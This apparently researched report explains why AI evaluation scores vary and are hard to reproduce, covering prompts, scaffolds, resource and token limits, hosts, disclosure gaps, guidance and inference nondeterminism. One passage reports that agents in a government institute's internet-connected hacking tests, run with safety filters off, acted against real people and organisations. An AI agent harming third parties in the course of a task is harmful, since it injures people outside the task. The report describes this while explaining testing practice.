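These figures compare the extremes of 30 options, some of them strange. GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, so the question mark was an outlier, and few testers would choose it. The line break, a common choice, was one of the best separators. Telling the model which separator is used also helped, raising Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

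Those models are old, and current tests often use no solved examples. Epoch AI studied a more typical case, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. It found that four evaluation libraries used four different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When it tried various prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that difference could be chance. Epoch AI also found that developers' GPQA scores matched independent ones. Ordinary changes in prompt wording probably matter little for a reasoning model on a multiple-choice test.

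The interface that connects the software to the model can have a larger effect on the score. OpenAI reports that SWE-bench Verified scores improve by up to 3% when testers use its newer interface instead of the older, widely copied one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the copied one on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. One reason could be that an interface drops some of the information a model needs from one turn to the next.

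Several companies often host the same open model, and Epoch AI got different scores from different hosts for every open model it tested. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. On Amazon's service, the requested reasoning effort never reached the model, so "low", "medium" and "high" gave the same performance. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it wouldn't do for a published score, so the gaps partly reflect the hosts' reliability. A careful tester would see an error message and retry the request, but a setting that is dropped without an error is harder to notice.

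### Memory, time and a changing internet

Anthropic began its study of infrastructure because its own Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and killed any container that went above it, even for a moment. Up to 6% of tasks failed this way or through other faults in the system. The leaderboard used a different company's sandboxes, which allow short bursts above the recommendation.

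Anthropic then ran the whole benchmark at six resource levels, from the strict limit to no limit, and kept the Claude model, the tasks and everything else the same. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Raising memory above three times the recommended amount increased the score by almost 4 points but reduced infrastructure failures by only 1.6 points. A small increase in memory had made the test more reliable, but this larger one made it easier, because agents could install large packages or run heavy test programs and so use some solutions that had been impossible. Going from the strict limit to no limit raised the score by 6 percentage points in total.

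The effect of extra memory depends on how much the tasks need. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops. Until they do, it advises people to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the set-ups are known to match. This advice would be sensible even if memory made no difference, because Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs of the same agents.

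Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, releasing the corrected set as version 2.1 in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution. Nine had broken or changed because they relied on something online. The maintainers had frozen the containers so that everyone would run the same test, but an agent that downloads a package gets whatever is online that day. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher on version 2.1, with no change to the model or the agent.

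For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set limits on memory, processing power and time. It ran the tasks with far more of each than they needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Testers can also use the version number to decide what to do with old results. If the first part changes, they have to rerun the models. If only the second part changes, they can regrade saved attempts, and if only the third changes, the old scores are still valid. This is more helpful than Inspect Evals' task versions, which don't show whether regrading would be enough.

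Until this summer, AISI, a government institute, let agents use the internet in its hacking tests because a real attacker could. In August it disclosed that agents in one of these tests had acted against real people and organisations. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that such access was standard in its cyber testing and that it had also switched off the model providers' safety filters.

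AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and introduced live monitoring, new test designs and tighter controls on internet access. It could resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The controls were necessary, but an agent that can no longer download a hacking tool or look up a known flaw may score lower than it would have in the spring. It also has fewer chances to find a solution online, which would make a lower score more accurate. To compare a new model with an old one, AISI would have to rerun the old one under the new controls.

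### Token budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a large study of how much scores depend on the amount of work an agent is allowed to do. They tested six Claude and GPT models on five benchmarks with a single ReAct scaffold in Inspect. They also included earlier AISI results from two sets of hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

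They gave each attempt 5 to 30 million tokens, far more than usual on most of the benchmarks. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. Inspect showed the model whether each answer was right in half the attempts, and confirmed only that the answer had been saved in the other half.

For each attempt, they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score, so they didn't have to run each model again at every budget. The score at a budget of a million tokens, for example, is the average of the best scores from all attempts, counting as zero any attempt that took more than a million tokens to reach its best score. This saves a lot of money, but it assumes that a model would work the same way if it were told it had a smaller budget.

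The first gain in the table comes from raising the usual budget to the study's limit. The second comes from allowing more than one answer. Both are in percentage points, averaged over the six models. They overlap, so they can't be added.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
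| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many fields, and FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems. Scores on both rose a lot with larger budgets. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, mainly because testers already run them with generous limits. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

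The gains from repeated answers are harder to interpret. A model got credit for any right answer, even one it later replaced with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini again graded HealthBench, and the best of several imperfect grades will tend to be too high. Giving credit for any right answer is realistic for a hacking test, since an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked and try again, but a patient who gets five different answers from a chatbot can't tell which one is right.

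Small budgets can also hide differences between models. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A tester with a small budget would therefore underestimate the gap between old and new models, and might conclude that progress had slowed. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish scores across a range of budgets and compare models over the same range.

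Using more tokens doesn't always raise a score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the hacking benchmark Cybench with BOTS v1, in which agents investigate attacks as a defender would. Scores on Cybench rose with spending, but bigger budgets brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where an agent can spend a lot of money examining the wrong evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on BOTS v1 with fewer tokens and less money than some of its rivals.

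### One harness for every model, or the best one for each?

A tester can either run every model in the same scaffold or look for the one that suits each model best. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, runs all models on SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that offers only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives fairness as the reason. If every model has the same prompt, tools and limits, no model can score higher just because its developer spent more time on the scaffold. Other testers can also copy a plain scaffold easily, and results are easier to compare from year to year.

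Developers' own scores often lack this consistency. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified for successive models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used 489 of the 500 tasks and included a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning back on and averaged 25 trials, and for later models it averaged five. Each change may have improved the test, but part of the increase in scores from one model to the next could come from the method. Epoch AI adds that a tester who customises the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark.

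But a shared harness can still favor some models over others. The HAL team assumed that one scaffold would serve all models about equally well, yet with that scaffold Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below its predecessor, Opus 4.1. After the Claude Code result, the team began looking for scaffolds that suit particular models. It expects the problem to grow as developers train their models to work with their own agents.

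The case for using the best available harness is much stronger when testing for dangerous capabilities. Criminals and hostile governments will use whatever works, and they have no need to use the same harness for every model. If an institute tests a model's hacking skill with a harness that limits its performance, it may call a dangerous model safe, which is a worse mistake than ranking models unfairly.

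Testing with the best harness has its own problems. Testers don't know when they have found it, so the result depends on how long they looked. Companies also update their agents often. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, some agents set the model's reasoning effort themselves, which is one reason Epoch AI reports those scores for a model and an agent together.

The most useful approach is to start with a plain scaffold and then run the developer's own agent on the same tasks. METR did this and found no clear difference, which is good evidence that its ordinary results don't badly understate the models. At HAL, the second run showed that the first had missed nearly half of what Opus 4.5 could do. Inspect SWE has made the second run fairly easy to set up, although the tokens can still be expensive. A tester who can afford only one run should use the common scaffold to follow a trend,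 or the strongest known scaffold to judge whether a model is safe to release.

Even a shared scaffold sometimes needs replacing. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified with a simple loop and also offers results from Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 it upgraded the loop, the test environments and the token limits, and scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI reran the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart.

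## What can others rerun when prompts and scaffolds are not published?

A developer that runs a private hacking test in Inspect has a log with nearly every detail of the run. A university researcher who wants to check the result may have only the published report, with the score, the number of tasks and a paragraph about the method. The researcher can write similar tasks and test the model on them, but a different score wouldn't show that the developer's was wrong.

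### What an outsider needs

The researcher needs ten things to repeat the developer's test. A log from a shared framework contains most of them, but the developer decides whether anyone else sees the log.

| Needed for a rerun | In a normal Inspect log? | What a developer can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and answers | Yes | The whole set, or all but a few examples |
| Prompts | Yes, as the model received them | The exact wording, by publishing only a summary |
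| Scaffold | Partly: its name, settings and messages | The code |
| Tools | Yes, with each call and its result | The definitions, and any private software behind them |
| Limits on tokens, time or steps | Yes | The numbers |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Only those the evaluator set | All of them |
| Model version | Only the provider's name for it | Access, if the developer tested an internal version |
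| Safeguard state | No | Whether the safety filters were on |
| Grader and its prompt | Yes | Either or both |
| Number of attempts | Yes, for that run | Other runs that it discarded |

Safeguards can greatly affect scores in tests of dangerous knowledge. A developer may test a version of its model that answers every question, while outsiders can use only the public version, which refuses many of them. The outsiders' lower score would then reflect the safeguards as well as the model's knowledge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and to describe any attempts to get around them.

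Discarded runs are harder for an outsider to detect. If a developer tries ten prompts and reports only the best result, the log of that run can be accurate and the score still too high, because the prompt may have suited those questions by luck. A rerun with the same prompt and questions would probably give the same high score. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected. It also suggests choosing prompts on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest.

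### What system cards tell an outsider

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compares what eight developers had reported about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts in tests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An outsider can copy the five attempts, but can't copy a "flexible" limit without knowing how many tokens were allowed on each task.

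A system card may also give the wrong setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally gave "max" as the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to "high". It also corrected figures in three sections that were labelled Mythos instead of Fable. Anyone who used the original setting could have got a lower score and looked for the cause in their own software. Developers could avoid many such errors by copying settings into the card automatically from the logs.

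Tests can change after publication too. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a note to GPT-6 Astra's system card saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. These results allow comparisons between Astra and later models on the updated tests, but an outsider who reruns one of the tests has to know which version produced the score they are checking.

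If a card names a public benchmark, outsiders can at least get the tasks. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark that CAISI ported to Inspect. Anthropic also uses its internal set of hacking tests to draw the general conclusion that the two models match or exceed Mythos 5. Outsiders can't rerun any tests in that set that Anthropic keeps private.

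### Settings missing from public results

In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues measured how often public results come with the settings needed for a rerun. They built a website that combines test results with information about the models and benchmarks. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and nearly 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Many of the results come from the database that Batzner and colleagues describe in *Every Eval Ever*.

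Reuel and colleagues sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. For ordinary tests, they looked only for the temperature and the maximum reply length. For agent tests, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits. At least one of these details was missing from 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent test lacked both the plan and the limits.

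This standard is low because it doesn't require the prompt, so some of the remaining 3.5% may also be impossible to rerun. The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues checked for 28 items of information, such as what a benchmark measures and its known weaknesses, and the median benchmark had about three (10.7%).

These figures probably exaggerate how much developers leave out. Some entries come from leaderboards, and a setting that appears only in a developer's PDF may never have reached the database. Some reasoning models also don't accept a temperature setting, so a blank may be correct. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any site that used the same sources. That is fair, but the 96.5% then measures how often readers of public results can't find the settings, not how often developers keep them secret.

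They also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside party had reported a score for the same model and benchmark. On average, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. One possible reason is that the database can import logs directly from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's framework, which outside testers often use. If so, the comparison supports using shared frameworks, because settings are much more likely to become public when software records them in a standard form.

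Missing settings matter less when several parties have tested the same model, because readers can at least see whether the results agree. But 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Different organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of those differences will be due to chance, but readers can't tell which ones without the settings.

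### Why 5 of 85 studies could be rerun

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, a team led by Florian Angermeir tried to repeat published work. The paper covers 85 articles from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. The team chose 78 from one conference because they included experiments with language models, and seven from the other because they also had a badge for sharing their materials, so the sample may be slightly better than average.

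Of the 85 articles, 69 used OpenAI models. Eighteen of those seemed at first to come with complete, working code and data, but closer inspection showed that only five did. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500. It then checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of its own results.

| What the study tested | Reruns | Outcome |
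|---|---|---|
| Translating programs between languages | 15 | Not reproduced: the published success rate for Python was 79.9%, and the reruns gave 45.6–55.3% |
| Summarising code | 30 | Not reproduced: the study's new prompting method did worse than the ordinary one on two of three languages |
| Writing search patterns for text | 30 | Mostly not reproduced: 5 of 26 figures were within range |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | 30 | Partly reproduced: about two-thirds of the figures were within range |
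| Extracting structure from computer logs | 30 | Partly reproduced: 25 of 32 figures were within range |

The team tested the results of only five of the 85 studies and reproduced none of them in full. Of the other 80, it excluded 16 because they used models from companies other than OpenAI. The remaining 64 lacked usable materials or depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

The three failures do not show that the original results were wrong, either. The translation study had named its model only as "GPT-4", so the team had to guess the version. Three other studies used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the team ran them all on a version from January 2024, although one paper specified the June 2023 version. The large drop in the translation study could reflect a different model, a mistake in the original or a fault in the rebuilt software. If the authors had published the exact version and it was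 still available, the team could have ruled out the first explanation. The team also chose not to ask the original authors for help, which kept the test independent but left gaps that the authors might easily have filled.

One of the partial successes is also less impressive than it sounds. In the study of security flaws, the share of the model's warnings that were correct ranged from 50% to 82% across the team's reruns of one configuration. The published figure of 75.2% falls within that range, but a range that wide was very likely to include it.

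The team also checked what all 85 articles disclosed. Fifty reported their prompts or prompt templates, but only 29 gave the temperature and 14 gave other sampling settings. Eight didn't name the model. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 provided materials too incomplete to repair. Among the 18 that had seemed usable, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of other software, which affected six studies each, while withdrawn models affected five.

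A shared framework would have recorded many of the missing details, but it wouldn't have kept an old model available or made the authors upload their missing files.

Checking the materials once, before publication, doesn't seem to be enough either. The conferences had given some papers a badge certifying that other researchers could reuse their code, but about a year later half of those papers no longer met the badge's requirements, if they ever had. These materials came from academics, who are under pressure to share their methods, and conference reviewers had inspected them. Companies describing internal safety tests have more reasons to withhold details.

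### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

The most common reason for withholding test questions is that published ones end up in the training data of later models. A model that has seen the answers will score well whether or not it has the skill being tested. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED), adds that a developer can use a published test to generate similar questions and train on those. Test authors sometimes include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test and remove it from their data. This works only if developers look for the string, and it doesn't stop them from training on similar questions.

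There is a strong case for keeping questions and answers private, along with the full log, which contains both. The case is weaker for prompts and scaffolds, which usually contain no answers. The International Network warns that training on a benchmark's format can also raise a score, so publishing prompts and scaffolds carries some risk, but that risk does not justify withholding a token limit.

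Keeping questions secret also offers little protection if the developer under test holds them. Rival companies can't train on them, but the developer could, even by accident. ISED considers impartial outside bodies well suited to holding private questions, but even they have to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a model that runs there. The EU's code of practice, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits developers to get an external evaluator's permission before storing or analysing what passes through their systems during the evaluator's tests.

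Publishing some test materials would be dangerous. Questions about making a biological weapon may contain part of the recipe, and a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards would help anyone who wants to misuse the model. A strong hacking scaffold could be as useful to a criminal as to a tester. ISED recommends withholding such material from the public and publishing a description of how the testers made and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. Outsiders can then judge whether the test was sensible, though they can't check the score.

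Developers may also want to protect a scaffold because it has commercial value. ISED doesn't list this among its reasons for withholding information, but the EU code lets developers remove "sensitive commercial information" from the reports they publish. The argument is plausible for an internal system that took years of work and that no competitor has seen. It is much weaker for Claude Code or Codex CLI, which anyone can already run inside Inspect. A developer with a valuable scaffold can also publish a second score, obtained with a plain public scaffold such as `react()`. Outsiders could rerun that score, and the gap between the two would show roughly how much the private scaffold adds.

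These reasons don't justify withholding most of the settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for. The temperature, token limit and number of attempts reveal no test answers or weapon recipes, and few competitors would gain much from knowing them. The name of the grading model and the version of the tested model are usually just as harmless. Developers could publish all of these in a short table with little effort, even for their most sensitive tests, so they seem to omit them more out of habit than necessity.

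### Sharing part of a test

A developer or test author can publish the code and keep the questions private. Outsiders can then read the prompts, run the scorer on their own questions and look for bugs, but they can't check the published score or find wrong answers in the private set.

ISED also suggests releasing some of the questions. Outsiders can rerun these, and a model that does much better on them than on the private questions has probably trained on them. ISED says test authors have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk much, and that evaluators still disagree about how large.

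This check is weak on a small benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, 50 public and 150 private, and a model gets about 70% right. The standard error is about 6.5 points on the public part and 3.7 on the private part, so the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points (the square root of 6.5² + 3.7²). The model would have to score about 15 points higher on the public questions for the gap to exceed two standard errors, so training on a few leaked questions could easily go unnoticed.

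A public body can also keep the whole test private and run it on everyone's models. NIST has started a programme of this kind, initially for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The scores should be easy to compare because one tester uses the same set-up for every model. But no one else can rerun the test, so a mistake in NIST's questions or scoring could affect every model's score until NIST found it.

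The simplest compromise for logs is to publish the settings without the transcripts. Alongside each score, a developer could publish the settings file that Inspect exports, which leaves out the questions and the model's answers. The developer would first need to check that none of the solver's settings contains a secret prompt. The file would give outsiders many of the details that public results now lack, and they could start a run from it if the task and scaffold were also public.

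The developer could then give the full log to a few trusted people, or post it encrypted and send them the key. Encryption keeps the questions out of text that companies collect automatically from the web, but one careless recipient can still leak the whole test. Posting the encrypted log on the day the score is published would make it hard to replace the log unnoticed later. People without the key still couldn't read the log, so they would have to take its contents on trust.

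ISED recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies could get more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the model's developer could get full details of any weakness an outside tester finds. This is probably the best arrangement available for a test of biological weapons knowledge, but it makes the public depend on an institute that may have little time to repeat the test and may not publish what it finds.

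### What official guidance asks for, and whom it binds

In February 2026, the International Network published a list of practices on which its members had reached a preliminary consensus, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In longer guidance published in July, the Network asks evaluators to keep complete logs, including those of the grading model, and to record the model version, provider, code version, prompts, settings and scoring rules. It also recommends labelling each log as a trial, a development run or the final test, which would help an investigator find discarded attempts.

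The Network asks evaluators to keep these records but not to publish them in full. An evaluator could follow its advice on logs and still publish only a single percentage. The guidance also excludes tests of agents and safeguards, where scaffolds and filters matter most, though it says that many of its practices apply to agents.

ISED asks evaluators to "maximize transparency" by default, and at a minimum to explain the test's purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. If a language model did the grading, they should give its version and prompt. The disclosure should be detailed enough for others to repeat the test or see how it relates to their own use of the model.

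NIST released AI 800-2, its document on benchmark evaluations, as an initial public draft in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The International Network was still linking to the draft in July. NIST describes the document's practices as voluntary. In July, NIST also published a draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Standard templates could make missing settings easier to notice than they are in prose, because an omitted setting would leave a blank field.

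The EU's code has the most legal weight. Appendix 3.1 of its Safety and Security chapter commits developers to reproducible evaluations. The code defines these as evaluations that give consistent results with the same data, methods, code and conditions, and whose results other researchers and engineers should be able to validate.

The code then gives examples of how a developer may show this. An independent party can review or reproduce the results, the developer can securely give the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code, documentation, test environment and elicitation methods, or the developer can use public interfaces, standards and tools. These examples offer very different levels of assurance. A successful independent rerun shows that somebody else got the same result. Using a public tool such as Inspect shows only that the developer chose software that makes a rerun easier, and the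 developer could still keep its prompts, scaffold and questions secret. The AI Office would have good reason to find that insufficient, but the examples don't clearly rule it out.

The code requires developers to share more with outside evaluators than with the public. A developer must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It must give them adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It must also give them relevant information, such as the system prompt, test sets and earlier results, and enough computing power for reruns. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. The evaluators agree to protect commercial secrets. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

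Developers also have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after releasing a model. Regulators could therefore examine a result long after its publication, but they might not be able to rerun it, since the developer could have retired the model by then.

| Guidance | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| International Network's best practice | Published July 2026 | Nobody |
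| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, January 2026 | Nobody |
| ISED's advice | Government blog post | Nobody |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Published July 2025 | Developers that choose to sign |

Signing the code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But the EU's AI Act is law, and it requires developers to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models whether or not they sign. Developers that don't sign can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering its recall. It can therefore ask for unpublished prompts and scaffolds that university researchers don't have access to.

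## Why do identical runs give different scores, and how many runs are needed?

Running an evaluation again with the same prompts, scaffold and settings usually gives a different score, even for the developer that published the original result. The two scores may differ by a point or less on a test with thousands of questions, but they can differ by ten points on a test with 40 agent tasks. To judge whether a rerun disagrees with a published score, a tester has to know how much scores vary between identical runs.

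### Random sampling and rounding errors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software picks each one at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, the software instead always picks the most likely token. Two runs at temperature zero still often produce different text, even though this rule should make them identical.

The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a different order can change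 the last digits of its probabilities.

The same question can go through slightly different arithmetic when a server is busy than when it is quiet. Servers process requests from many users together in batches because this is faster, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. People often attribute the variation instead to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, the result never changed.

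The company tested the size of this effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Since only eight answers diverged there, most of the 80 versions must have split later.

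Either birthplace would be marked correct on a factual quiz, but on harder tests such differences between runs can affect the score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation would have been about the same if a coin toss had decided whether each answer was right, so temperature zero gave this model almost no stability. On MATH500, which has many more problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point.

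The models in this experiment normally stored numbers in a 16-bit format. When Yuan and colleagues used 32 bits, the variation on AIME'24 vanished. Testers with enough computing power can also use 32 bits for any model they run on their own machines.

### How one early difference grows

At the point where two answers split, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the model then wrote a different chain of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues found that the top tokens are often this close in reasoning models, which also write much longer answers and so have more points where their answers can split. For the model with the unstable AIME scores, the length of its answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,200 tokens between set-ups, compared with about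 120 and 210 for the two models that didn't reason at length.

An agent's runs can diverge further because its environment responds to what it does. For example, a model in a hacking test might be able to look at either a web server or a file server first. In one run it picks the web server, finds a weak login page and gets the flag in ten turns. In another, a tiny change in probability leads it to the file server, where a long listing fills its context. It starts guessing passwords and reaches the message limit. The first run scores 1 and the second scores 0, even though the model's skill is the same in both.

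If each turn has a 1% chance of a fork like this, the chance of at least one fork is about 13% in an attempt of 14 turns and 87% in an attempt of 200. Many forks don't affect the result, because the agent can reach the same outcome another way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task and found that they tended to use similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. The forks that do affect the result produce the differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between single runs.

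### Servers that give the same answer every time

Thinking Machines Lab also published a fix. It rewrote the kernels, the small GPU programs that do the model's arithmetic, so that each sum always runs in the same order regardless of batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. However, the new kernels were slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, which the company later cut to 42 seconds.

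Less than two weeks later, SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, added a deterministic mode built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. The mode also works above temperature zero. A tester can attach a seed to each request, and the same seed always produces the same random choices, so the tester can get repeatable answers without changing the temperature.

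The slowdown can be much greater on very large models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. Their system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt separately and pads the batch to a fixed size when generating answers. It produced 15–324% more text than servers with batch-invariant kernels. It guarantees identical output only on the same hardware and software, so a second tester with newer GPUs could still get different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a system designed to remove this limit by allowing only arithmetic that gives the same result on every type of GPU.

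Testers shouldn't assume that a deterministic mode works for their model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked the modes in SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. They compared a model's raw outputs bit for bit while varying the batch, splitting long prompts into different pieces, and reusing saved work from earlier requests. Three of the four configurations they tried passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed at least once in every category on Gemma 3 4B. The researchers' own system, also called Vosti, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a machine-checked proof, but it is slower than SGLang's mode.

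A mismatch in the last digit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these failures matter more for a long agent run than for a one-word answer. Even a perfectly deterministic run is only one of the many runs the model could have produced, and repeating it gives the same score without showing how lucky that score was. Determinism is most useful for finding faults. If two testers run the same open model deterministically on identical machines and still get different scores, something in their harnesses must differ.

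### Why outsiders can't do this with a closed model

Outsiders test a closed model through the provider's servers, so they can't control the kernels, the GPUs or which other users' requests share the batch. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't change this, and often isn't possible. Rabanser and colleagues could do it only for non-reasoning models, because the reasoning models didn't offer the setting. Some providers accept a seed, but it fixes only the random choice of tokens.

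Providers also have a commercial reason not to offer deterministic answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests at once, only one of which needed to be deterministic. All eleven had to go through the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. A provider could put testers on separate machines, but it would have to pay for those machines and keep their software up to date with the public service's. Until a provider does so, outsiders have to run the test several times and average the results.

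### The same model from different hosts

A tester without enough GPUs to run an open model can choose among many companies that host it, and Epoch AI's tests showed that the choice affects the score. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, began checking hosts after users reported strange benchmark results. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users' unsuitable settings caused many of these results, so the company required a temperature of 1.0 on its own service when the model is reasoning. But it also found widespread differences between its service and other companies'.

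Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host. It records how often the model calls a tool, and whether each call follows the required format. These are some of the results for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025:

| Host | Tool calls | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 99.0% |
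| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.8% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.1% |

A badly formatted call can use up one of an agent's turns or end its attempt. At Together's rate, an agent that made 14 calls would have only about a 10% chance of making no faulty ones. A tester using that host could easily conclude that Kimi was a weak agent.

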